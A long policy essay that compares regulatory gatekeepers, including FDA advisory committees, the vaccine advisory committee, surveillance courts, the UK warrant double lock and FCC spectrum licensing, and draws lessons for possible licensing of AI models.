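The company Biogen developed aducanumab, a drug that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22 per cent more slowly than patients on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. Biogen applied for approval anyway. The FDA's neurology office found the positive trial persuasive, but the agency's statistical reviewer did not.

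The committee met on 6 November 2020. One member voted that the positive trial alone gave strong evidence that the drug worked, eight voted that it did not and two were uncertain. Ten members voted that it was not reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, given everything else they had seen, and one was uncertain. The committee was more favourable about the drug's effect on the disease process, with five members seeing strong evidence of one and six uncertain.

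On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, called accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit. The FDA based its decision on the reduction in amyloid. Officials had told committee members at the November meeting that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the committee never voted on the argument the FDA used to approve the drug.

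Three members resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine who later co-wrote the Daval study. He called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history." Advisers can resign in protest because the committee is not their livelihood, but these resignations did not change the approval.

The drug failed commercially. Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had to judge for itself whether the drug was worth paying for, and the panel's public vote had already put the case against it on record. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

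Two House committees reported in December 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities," including unusually close cooperation between FDA staff and Biogen. The FDA had published its reasons for overruling its advisers and statisticians, so this is not the clearest evidence of capture. But the agency had wanted to approve the drug, and its advisers could not stop it.

### Fewer meetings

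An agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The FDA sent 55 per cent of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee and only 6 per cent in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. By law, the FDA must give reasons if it approves a wholly new drug without consulting a committee. Researchers whose work RAPS covered found these reasons broad and asked whether the agency had "stable, transparent criteria" for choosing which drugs to send to a committee.

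The decline became much steeper in 2025. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the FDA held 29 meetings across all its committees in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. In April 2025 the health department dismissed most of the staff who organised the meetings. No committee met to consider a drug application from July 2025 until 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026).

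One senior official, speaking anonymously to reporters, called the committees costly and slow and said that members "do not do their homework." The complaint about cost has some merit, since a company can spend millions of dollars preparing for a meeting. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness in children, spent that much after the FDA told it in July 2025 to expect one. The agency cancelled the meeting in August and rejected the drug in October.

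BioSpace calculated in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* that the FDA went against 43 per cent of panel votes in 2025, compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024. BioSpace counted only seven meetings in 2025, apparently using a narrower definition than Lawrence did, so the 43 per cent probably represents three decisions, which are too few to show a lasting change.

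The committees' membership may matter more. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. As commissioner, Makary also held public discussions with groups he called "expert panels." FDA officials told GAO that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover these groups, and Lawrence found that many consisted of people with similar views.

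The FDA has used its advisory committees more since Makary left. In July 2026 its gene therapy committee voted on treatments for muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS, and BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms, but to what end* reported that Sydnexis now has a date for the meeting it lost. The law had not changed, but practice reversed within months because the two commissioners held opposite views of the committees.

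### The removal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members, saying the committee had lost public trust because of conflicts of interest. He named eight replacements two days later and added more over the following months.

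The new committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, weakened the recommendation for Covid-19 vaccines in September, and in December dropped the advice that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children without consulting the committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, nine months after the dismissals, District Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January cuts and all of the new committee's votes, and blocked 13 of its 15 members from serving. He relied partly on the legal requirement that advisory committees be balanced. According to the website History of Vaccines, he found that only about six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. He called the decision to bypass the committee "an abandonment of the technical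 knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee," according to Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*.

The government has appealed only against the block on the 13 appointments (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*), so the suspension of the votes and of the January cuts stands while the lawsuit continues. In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn 2026), government lawyers complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." By the appeal hearing on 6 October, the committee had cancelled two meetings for lack of members, and its lawyers feared that a court would block any new appointees too.

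Judge Murphy could undo the votes of a badly chosen panel, but he did not reinstate the 17 dismissed experts, and a judge has no obvious way to assemble a good panel himself. The old recommendations remain in effect by default, but nobody can issue the committee's advice on flu shots or other vaccines, which would be a serious gap if a new vaccine arrived.

### Advice with legal force

The vaccine committee's recommendations matter more than an FDA committee's vote because other laws depend on them. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine at no charge. The committee itself also decides which vaccines a federal programme buys for children from poor families. Whoever controls its membership can therefore change who pays for vaccines.

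The Supreme Court ruled on a similar panel less than three weeks after the dismissals, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 volunteer experts who grade tests and treatments that prevent disease. Under the Affordable Care Act, most insurers must cover anything with an A or B grade at no charge to patients. Braidwood, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV. It argued that the task force's members had so much power that they were senior officers of the United States, whom the President must nominate and the Senate confirm.

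The Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the members were "inferior" officers, whom the health secretary may appoint, because the secretary can dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it takes effect. Congress had said that members should be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure." Kavanaugh held that these words did not take away the secretary's power to dismiss and overrule them. The dissenters thought Congress had never given the secretary the power to appoint the members.

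The requirement that insurers cover HIV prevention drugs for free survived the case because the experts who recommended the drugs answer to the health secretary, a political appointee. In July 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed the task force's next meeting. The court's reasoning would also apply to a panel with binding power over AI models. Its members would need either a superior who could overrule them or nomination by the President, and after *Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss even those nominees at will. Nuclear licensing boards have such superiors, since their scientists decide cases but commissioners can review the rulings. A purely advisory panel avoids these requirements, but officials can ignore its advice, as the FDA did when it approved aducanumab.

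### Cases that never reach a panel

Some panels have little influence because they review few cases. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department set up a group to review research expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens." These are viruses or bacteria that scientists have made more transmissible or deadly.

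The group's members were government experts in fields such as biosafety, ethics and law, and the department did not publish their names. They weighed the risks and benefits of a proposed experiment and advised the agency that wanted to pay for it. That agency, in practice usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first decided whether the proposal met the definition, and the group never saw proposals that the agency's staff thought did not. By early 2022 the group had reviewed only three projects.

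It did not review a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for experiments on bat coronaviruses. NIH staff concluded that nobody could reasonably expect the work to produce a pathogen of the kind the rules covered, and added a condition requiring the researchers to report unexpected viral growth. NIH has said that the viruses in those experiments could not have become the one that causes Covid-19 because they were too distantly related to it. The staff may have applied the definition correctly, but no outside reviewer could check their decision before the work went ahead.

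In 2023 GAO found that the policy did not explain what "reasonably anticipated" meant, although that phrase determined which projects went to review. Funders also had reasons to read the phrase narrowly, because referring a project delayed scientists whose work they had already judged worth funding and might start a public argument about it. The review group could not call in cases itself, and it had no authority over privately funded laboratories.

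## Wiretap warrants and the surveillance courts

The officials who reviewed risky pathogen research saw only the projects that funding agencies chose to send them. American investigators have far less choice about review, because the law normally requires them to get a judge's approval before they listen to someone's phone calls. The investigators bear the burden of proof. Nobody tells the target about the request, so the judge hears only from the investigators.

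### An ordinary criminal wiretap

In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects phone conversations. The following year Congress passed a wiretap law, usually called Title III, that requires police to meet stricter conditions for a wiretap than for a house search.

Before federal agents can apply for a warrant to tap a suspected drug dealer's phone, the Attorney General, or a senior Justice Department official whom the Attorney General has designated, must authorise the application. They can do so only for crimes listed in the statute. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court threw out wiretap evidence because the Attorney General's executive assistant had approved the request instead.

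An agent then swears to a written statement, called an affidavit. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires "a full and complete statement of the facts" behind the request. The affidavit must identify the phone and, if known, the people the agents expect to hear. It must also explain why ordinary methods, such as using informants or following the suspect, have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.

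A judge can approve the tap only after finding probable cause (a reasonable basis in the evidence) to believe that someone is committing a listed crime and that the tap will pick up conversations about it. The judge must also accept the explanation of why other methods are not enough, and can demand more evidence before deciding. Some legal scholars think judges have not enforced the rule about other methods very strictly.

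A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days. Agents must stop sooner if they get what they were looking for, and they must try not to record unrelated conversations. The judge can require regular progress reports. To continue after 30 days, agents must apply again and report what they have learned; otherwise the tap ends. Judges often grant extensions. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, they granted 1,242, and one federal drug wiretap in California was extended ten times and ran for 330 days.

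The suspect can object only later. The judge must normally have the people named in the order notified within 90 days of the tap ending. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, prosecutors cannot use the recordings in court unless every party receives the order and the application at least ten days before the trial or hearing. Defence lawyers can then ask a judge to exclude the recordings. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), they can also challenge the affidavit. If they prove that an agent lied or was reckless about the truth, and the rest of the affidavit would not have justified the warrant, the judge must exclude the evidence.

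This later challenge partly makes up for what the first hearing lacks. An agent who writes an affidavit knows that an opposing lawyer may read it line by line. The threat is weaker if the agents do not expect the case to reach trial, and people who are never charged have little reason to hire a lawyer.

### How often judges refuse criminal wiretaps

Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that ended in 2025, 873 in federal cases and 862 in state cases, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The total was 24 per cent lower than in 2024, largely because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog the year before. The summary of the office's report does not mention any refusals. *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table from the privacy organisation EPIC, shows that judges authorised 47,795 wiretaps from 2000 to 2018 and refused 13, or about one request in 3,700.

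A refusal rate that low could mean that judges sign whatever they receive, or that weak applications never reach them. Justice Department lawyers check each federal application, and a wiretap costs an average of $92,963, so agents have reasons to drop a doubtful case before filing it. Drug companies similarly drop most of their failures before the FDA has to decide. The number of refusals can't show which explanation is right, and the same problem affects the argument about the court that handles surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists.

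### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

For decades presidents ordered wiretaps for national security without asking a judge. In the 1970s a Senate investigation found that intelligence agencies had used this freedom to spy on Americans, including Martin Luther King Jr. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to approve such surveillance inside the United States.

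The Chief Justice chooses the court's 11 judges from the federal district judges. The U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* requires them to come from at least seven of the regional circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington. They serve on the court for up to seven years, according to PolicyRisk, and keep their ordinary jobs, with the same protection from dismissal as other federal judges.

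Critics worry more that one person picks all the judges. In 2013, ten of the 11 judges had first become federal judges under Republican presidents. That may have influenced the court's view of government power, though a judge's party is a poor predictor of any single ruling.

The government must submit a draft application to the surveillance court at least seven days before it wants a ruling, except in emergencies. According to the presiding judge's *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013), a lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, often phones the government with questions and writes an analysis for the judge on duty that week. The judge may then approve the application, ask for more information, impose conditions or hold a hearing.

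The government has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, but not that the target has committed a crime. The judge hears only the government's side, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. An order against an American can last for 90 days, three times as long as a criminal wiretap order.

Most targets never learn about the surveillance. A defendant in a criminal trial gets notice if prosecutors plan to use the results, but the Attorney General can object to disclosing the application, and a judge then reviews it in private. In 2014 a district judge in Chicago became the first to order the government to show a FISA application to defence lawyers, but an appeals court reversed the order. Agents who apply to the FISA court therefore have little reason to expect that an opposing lawyer will ever check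 what they wrote.

### The rubber stamp charge

From 1979 to 2012 the surveillance court approved about 33,900 applications and refused 11 or 12, depending on how one counts. These numbers became famous in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its surveillance programmes and critics called the court a rubber stamp.

Judge Reggie Walton replied that the annual figures covered only final applications. The government often changed its drafts after talking to the court, and dropped some when a judge was unlikely to approve them. The court began counting these changes, and Walton (2013) reported in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted between July and September had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Lawfare, a website on national security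 law, noted that the court had left typing errors out of the count.

The 24.4 per cent figure covers only three months, and it includes changes to the information in an application as well as changes to the powers the government received. An application would count even if the agent only added a missing fact and then got everything he had asked for. The letter also gave critics a new argument. It said that the court's lawyers might meet government officials two or three times a week, Texas Public Radio (2013) reported. Regular contact helps the staff spot problems early, but it may also lead them to see the government's lawyers as colleagues.

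Congress settled part of the argument in 2015 by requiring official statistics. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now counts a draft as refused if the government drops it after learning that the court would refuse it. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, changed 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 completely. Those 26 complete refusals were more than twice the total for the first 34 years of the old count.

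Applications have since fallen by more than three-quarters, to 352 in 2024. Agencies may have become more selective, or may be relying more on a programme that does not need individual orders. The table shows requests for electronic surveillance and physical searches, which make up most of the court's work. The 2025 figures come from a Department of Justice report (2026).

| Proposed applications | 2024 | 2025 |
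|---|---|---|
| Total | 308 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive changes | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Refused in part | 15 | 15 |
| Refused completely | 0 | 3 |

Judges changed or refused 26 per cent of the applications they decided in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2025 (one application from 2024 was decided in 2025). Under the older counting method, which starts from final applications, the same court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance in 2025, eight of them with modifications.

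Even the newer figures are hard to interpret. Adding a reporting requirement or shortening the surveillance counts as a modification, so some of the 82 changes may have been minor. But an application does not count as modified if the government adds facts to satisfy a judge and leaves the proposed order unchanged. The figures are good evidence that the judges read the applications and challenge them, but much weaker evidence that the judges can tell when the government's account is wrong.

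### When the government's account was wrong

In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 FISA applications in terrorism cases. The following year the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) introduced the Woods Procedures, which required agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application.

The next big failure involved a surveillance programme rather than an individual. In 2008 Congress had added Section 702 to FISA, letting the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect once a year, but it does not approve individual targets.

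In May 2011 government lawyers told the court that the NSA had been collecting whole bundles of internet messages when only one message in the bundle concerned a target. Judge John Bates asked how many of the messages were between people inside the United States. NSA staff checked a sample of about 50,000 items by hand, and Bates concluded from the results that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of such messages a year.

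That October Bates ruled that parts of the NSA's rules violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the court had been led to believe". This was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major programme. The NSA tightened its rules, and Bates approved them in November.

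Bates showed his independence by ruling against the NSA, the country's largest intelligence agency, once he had the facts. But the court had approved the programme in earlier years without understanding how it worked, and it learned the truth only because the government told it. The judges had no engineers who could examine the NSA's equipment, so the measurement Bates relied on in his ruling also came from the NSA.

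The case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, involved facts that a judge might have understood easily. The FBI suspected Page of working with Russia and obtained a surveillance order in October 2016 and three later renewals. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

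Agents had not told the court that another US agency had approved Page as a contact for several years, which might have explained some of his meetings with Russians. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say Page was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so. The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents were funding. Agents interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of the reports, but the renewal applications left this out.

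The Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the order. The department nevertheless conceded that the last two applications had not established probable cause. Four different judges had approved the four applications, and none of them could find out what the agents had omitted.

The Inspector General then reviewed 29 other applications involving Americans to see whether Page's case was an exception. The FBI could not find the Woods file for four of them. The other 25 all contained statements that were wrong or that the file did not support, averaging about 20 problems each. The Justice Department and the FBI checked the same 29 applications and told the court that only two errors were material, and that neither would have invalidated an order. Most of the mistakes were therefore small, but agents had widely neglected a rule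 designed to protect the court, and only an auditor with access to the files noticed.

A surveillance court judge receives a summary written by the people who want the order and normally cannot check it against the raw files, whereas FDA reviewers can rerun a company's analysis. The court's lawyers can ask whether the summary is complete, but they may miss an omission if they don't know what to ask about.

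### Outside advisers

The Snowden leaks also led Congress to give the court access to outside advisers. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) describes critics' concern that, without an opposing side, judges did not hear enough about privacy and civil liberties. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the court to keep a list of at least five outsiders with security clearances whom it could appoint as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. If a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must appoint one or explain why that would not be appropriate.

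The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* had noted that the court could already invite such advice, so the law mainly made it harder for judges to go without it. The court's list of *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* includes law professors, private lawyers and several technologists, such as the chief technology officer of a cybersecurity firm. New members were added in February 2026.

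The advisers have less freedom than a defence lawyer. Under the U.S. Code, they must keep to the issues the court identifies. They do not represent the target and may argue for or against the government. The law also does not require an adviser in ordinary factual cases such as Page's. An adviser in that case would probably have read the same misleading affidavit as the judge.

Chin, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, interviewed two former surveillance court judges and three former senior government lawyers. Chin found that advisers had not substantially delayed the collection of intelligence, but the available record suggested that they had done little for privacy. Five interviews with insiders are a small sample, and much of the record is secret. The finding on delay still matters because delay is the usual objection to letting the court hear the other side.

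After the Page report, the court asked one of its advisers, the former Justice Department official David Kris, to assess the FBI's plans to prevent such errors. He told the judges that the plans did not go far enough. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to involve advisers in more cases, including sensitive ones about political campaigns, religious groups and the press, but the wider bill never became law.

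Congress made smaller changes in 2024. The court must now appoint an adviser when it reviews the annual rules under Section 702, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The courts made seven appointments that year, involving five people, and never used either exception, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Renewals should go back to the judge who granted the original order where practicable, which might make it easier to notice that an agent's account has changed.

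### The law in 2026

The new duty to appoint an adviser may soon have nothing to apply to. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. But in March the court had approved another year of collection, and according to the Congressional Research Service, such approvals stay in force until they expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the March approval will expire on 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

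The government would then generally need an individual order for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, while the court handled 257 applications for surveillance and searches that year. Many of the foreign targets would also not qualify for an individual order, because they are not agents of a foreign power. A court of 11 part-time judges can review the rules of a system that large, but not each decision.

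The public has not seen the March ruling. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the judge had found serious problems with the tools agencies use to filter searches of the collected messages. The law required publication by 13 September, but the order was still secret in early December. The Director of National Intelligence, who leads the agencies the ruling criticises, is responsible for releasing it. Congress is therefore debating the programme without the court's most recent findings.

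The main dispute is over searches of messages that Americans exchanged with foreign targets. FBI staff can search these messages for an American's name without a warrant if they have internal approval. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress asking it to require a court order before any such search. The government argues that delays in restoring Section 702 would endanger lives. Supporters of the current rules can also point to the fall in these searches, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. If each search in 2025 had needed its own order, the surveillance court would have received about 29 times as many requests as it did for surveillance and searches.

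Some members of both parties want to restore the law through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) notes that the new Democratic majority would probably change the programme if the decision waited for the next Congress. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the law in the bill.

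### Emergencies

In emergencies, both wiretap laws allow surveillance to begin before a judge approves it. Under Title III, a senior official can let an officer start a wiretap if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, or in certain cases involving national security or organised crime. The officer must apply to a judge within 48 hours of the first interception. If the judge refuses, the wiretap must stop and prosecutors cannot use the recordings.

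The Attorney General can start emergency surveillance under FISA after concluding that the facts would justify an ordinary order, but has to inform a judge of the surveillance court at the time and submit an application within seven days. Surveillance must end after seven days unless the court has approved it. The original limit in 1978 was 24 hours. Congress raised it to 72 hours in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and to seven days in 2008.

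Under these rules the government can act first but must then persuade a judge. It loses the power if it misses the deadline, so officials cannot prolong the surveillance by delaying the paperwork. If the judge refuses, officers have already heard the calls, but the refusal removes much of the incentive to abuse the procedure. Some of the American bills would allow emergency orders against AI models, which raise the same question of how soon the government must justify itself.

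### The British double lock

In the United Kingdom, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant to intercept communications, and a judge then has to approve the decision. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced this "double lock". For police requests to hack a device, a chief constable usually takes the minister's place.

The judges, called judicial commissioners, must hold or have held high judicial office. They serve renewable three-year terms, and the government cannot normally remove one without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Renewable terms give the Prime Minister, who appoints the commissioners, more influence over them than an American president has over a life-tenured judge, though many commissioners have retired from the bench and have little to gain from pleasing the Prime Minister.

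By law, commissioners must apply the principles of judicial review when they check whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. These principles normally leave the original decision-maker some room for judgement. A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons, and the applicant can ask the head of the system, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to reconsider. In urgent cases a warrant can take effect before a commissioner sees it, but it lapses unless one approves it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue.

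Refusals are as rare as in the United States. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, the office that supports the commissioners, records 13 refusals among roughly 7,200 warrants and other requests that commissioners could have turned down. Eight were for requests to hack targeted devices, and only one was for an ordinary interception warrant, out of 3,059. Commissioners asked for clarification in another 93 cases and approved most of them after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request. A 2025 IPCO notice about the previous year's report also described refusals as few, in line with earlier years.

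The first lock may explain part of this, because an application that has to satisfy a minister's officials may be better prepared when it reaches a judge. But a judge may also be reluctant to contradict a minister on national security. As with the American figures, the number of refusals does not show which explanation is right.

Britain gives its judges more technical help than the United States does. A Technology Advisory Panel of experts from universities, government and industry advises the commissioners on how changing technology affects surveillance and how to intrude less on privacy. Professor Muffy Calder chaired it in 2024, when its members joined inspections of the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ and of several police forces. Commissioners can consult the panel before deciding on a warrant, but it has no vote, and a commissioner remains responsible for the decision.

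IPCO's inspections matter at least as much as the panel. Its staff carried out 393 in 2024, checking how public bodies had used their powers. An agency that misdescribes its methods in an application therefore risks an inspection by the judge's own staff, who may bring an engineer. An American surveillance court judge relies mainly on the Justice Department to report such problems.

IPCO's weak point is its funding. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants that commissioners review, also sets the office's budget. IPCO received £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 per cent less than the year before, although its workload had grown. It had already reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

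The office also still needs the government's cooperation to see documents. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, access to certain assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the refusal and received the documents in September 2024.

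## Spectrum licensing by the Federal Communications Commission

In the early 1920s, the Secretary of Commerce licensed American radio stations under a 1912 law that Congress had written with the telegraph in mind. The law required every station to have a licence but said little about when the Secretary could refuse one, whereas the statutes that wiretap judges apply in Britain and the United States set out what the government has to show. By 1925 hundreds of stations were broadcasting music and news, and two on the same frequency could drown each other out.

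### The Zenith case

In 1923 an appeals court in Washington ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had to license anyone who met the statute's conditions. Hoover could still try to limit interference through the terms of each licence. In September 1925 his department licensed the Zenith Radio Corporation to broadcast near Chicago for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. That December Zenith broadcast at other times and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted it.

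In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), the federal trial court in Chicago ruled for Zenith. Judge James Wilkerson held that Congress had written the rules for stations itself and had not let the Secretary add more. He asked what "test or standard" Congress had set to control such a power if the law did grant it. He refused to stretch a criminal statute to cover what Congress had left out.

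The Justice Department adopted the same view in July 1926, after which stations could ignore the hours, power and frequencies set in their licences. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes the result as chaos on the airwaves. Almost 200 new stations started up before Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927, ten months after Wilkerson's ruling.

Officials who turn an old statute into a licensing system, as LawAI thinks the Commerce Department has done with AI export controls, run the same risk. The system can work for years while everyone cooperates, but one company willing to go to court can get it struck down, and the court has nothing to replace it with.

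Some scholars doubt that the interference proved the need for a commission. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) cites research suggesting that the best way to settle rights had been the older practice of letting the first station to use a frequency keep it. In November 1926 an Illinois state court used much the same principle to protect the Chicago Tribune's station from a newcomer. Courts might have built a workable system case by case, but Congress created a commission before they could.

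The 1927 law created the Federal Radio Commission, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced in 1934. Nobody could broadcast without the new commission's prior approval, and it was to grant a licence if "public interest, convenience, or necessity" would be served. Congress gave no other answer to Wilkerson's question about a standard. Under current law, however, a station already on the air keeps its licence until the FCC decides whether to renew it.

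Congress at first gave judges an unusually large role. The appeals court in Washington could take new evidence and replace the commission's decision with its own. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to review one of these rulings because the lower court was acting as "a superior and revising agency in the same field." Congress then limited judges to questions of law and told them to accept findings supported by substantial evidence. According to the Federal Judicial Center, one expert calculated in 1938 that the appeals court had set aside the commission's findings once in seven years.

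From the late 1930s the judges demanded more detailed reasons. To refuse a new station, for example, the commission had to find facts such as whether the station's frequency and power would cause interference. Its engineers could answer that kind of question, but they could not determine which of several technically sound applicants deserved the licence.

### Hearings and the Miami Channel 10 affair

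When several qualified applicants wanted the same licence, the commission held a comparative hearing. Each applicant's lawyers called witnesses and cross-examined the others'. An examiner recommended a winner, and the commissioners then voted. They considered factors such as whether the owners would run the station themselves, what else they owned and what programmes they promised. The licence was free but could be worth millions of dollars.

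Four companies competed for the license to Channel 10 in Miami. The examiner recommended a local radio company, but in February 1957 the commissioners chose a subsidiary of National Airlines. A year later, a House subcommittee heard allegations that one commissioner, Richard Mack, had sold his vote. Broadcasting Telecasting (1958), a trade magazine, put the sum at $2,650. The money came from Thurman Whiteside, a Miami lawyer whom the subcommittee's chief counsel called a "fixer" for the airline.

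Mack denied selling his vote and said his conscience was clear about the loans and gifts he had accepted from an old friend. He resigned in March 1958 under pressure from the White House and Congress. Time magazine reported that over two years he had received $35,000 in salary and $41,000 from outside sources. Mack was tried with Whiteside for conspiracy but never convicted. The jury deadlocked after almost 14 weeks, with 11 of the 12 jurors for conviction, according to The Miami Herald.

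The misconduct in the Miami case went beyond Mack. When the FCC reopened the case, it disqualified three of the four applicants, including the one the examiner had recommended, because all three had privately tried to influence commissioners. It gave the channel to the fourth. The appeals court came across similar allegations about Channel 5 in Boston in the House evidence on Miami, and Television Digest (1958) reported that the FCC had opened an inquiry into Channel 9 in Orlando. The Boston dispute lasted longest. The FCC awarded that channel in 1957 and took it away in 1969, and the new owner went on air in 1972.

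Neither the hearing nor an ordinary appeal would have exposed Mack, because the official record did not mention Whiteside. Congress found the payments because its investigators could demand financial records. Mack also had less to fear from a bad decision than a drug reviewer does, whose agency loses standing when a medicine kills people. Miami would get a television station whoever won, and few viewers would know whether another applicant would have run a better one.

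### Coase's argument

In 1959, the year after Mack resigned, the economist Ronald Coase published *The Federal Communications Commission*. The usual defence of the hearings was that frequencies are scarce, so the government has to choose who uses them. Coase answered that almost everything of value, including land and steel, is scarce and normally goes to those who pay for it.

Coase also thought that the phrase "public interest, convenience, or necessity" had no definite meaning and that the commission's inconsistent decisions had not given it one, so applicants could not know what would win. When officials hand out rights worth millions this way, applicants will use whatever influence they have, especially if they suspect their rivals of doing the same. The conduct of the Miami applicants fits this well. In Coase's view, selling the licences would remove the temptation, while replacing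 Mack with an honest commissioner would not.

Hazlett notes that Coase credited the idea of auctioning spectrum to Leo Herzel, who had proposed it in a 1951 article while a student. When Coase explained his plan to the FCC in December 1959, a commissioner still asked whether it was a joke.

Congress did not allow auctions until 1993, although the White House and the FCC had asked for them almost every year since 1981. Hazlett argues that Congress waited because free licences were useful to politicians and regulators. The First Amendment limits how far the government can dictate what stations broadcast, but a station owner with a valuable free licence has a reason to please the people who renew it. The 1993 law fits this theory because it allowed auctions for mobile phone licences but not for broadcast radio or television.

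If Hazlett is right, a vague standard can also give a gatekeeper power over the companies it licenses that no statute openly grants. An AI developer that needed approval "in the public interest" might end up making concessions unrelated to safety, as drug companies may have done when the White House linked fast reviews to lower prices.

### Lotteries and auctions

The FCC gave up hearings for most licences because it had too many to award. In the early 1980s it planned to issue two cellular phone licences in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the 30 largest markets and then, with permission from Congress, awarded the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989.

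A lottery removes any reason to bribe a commissioner, but it attracts people who only want to sell the licence. The FCC tried to keep them out by making every entrant prove that it had the money and skill to run a phone network. Firms known as application mills then prepared the engineering plans and financial documents for anyone who paid. According to Hazlett, the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 280 for each licence, and applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion. One group won the Cape Cod licence in 1989 and soon sold it to a phone company for about $41 million.

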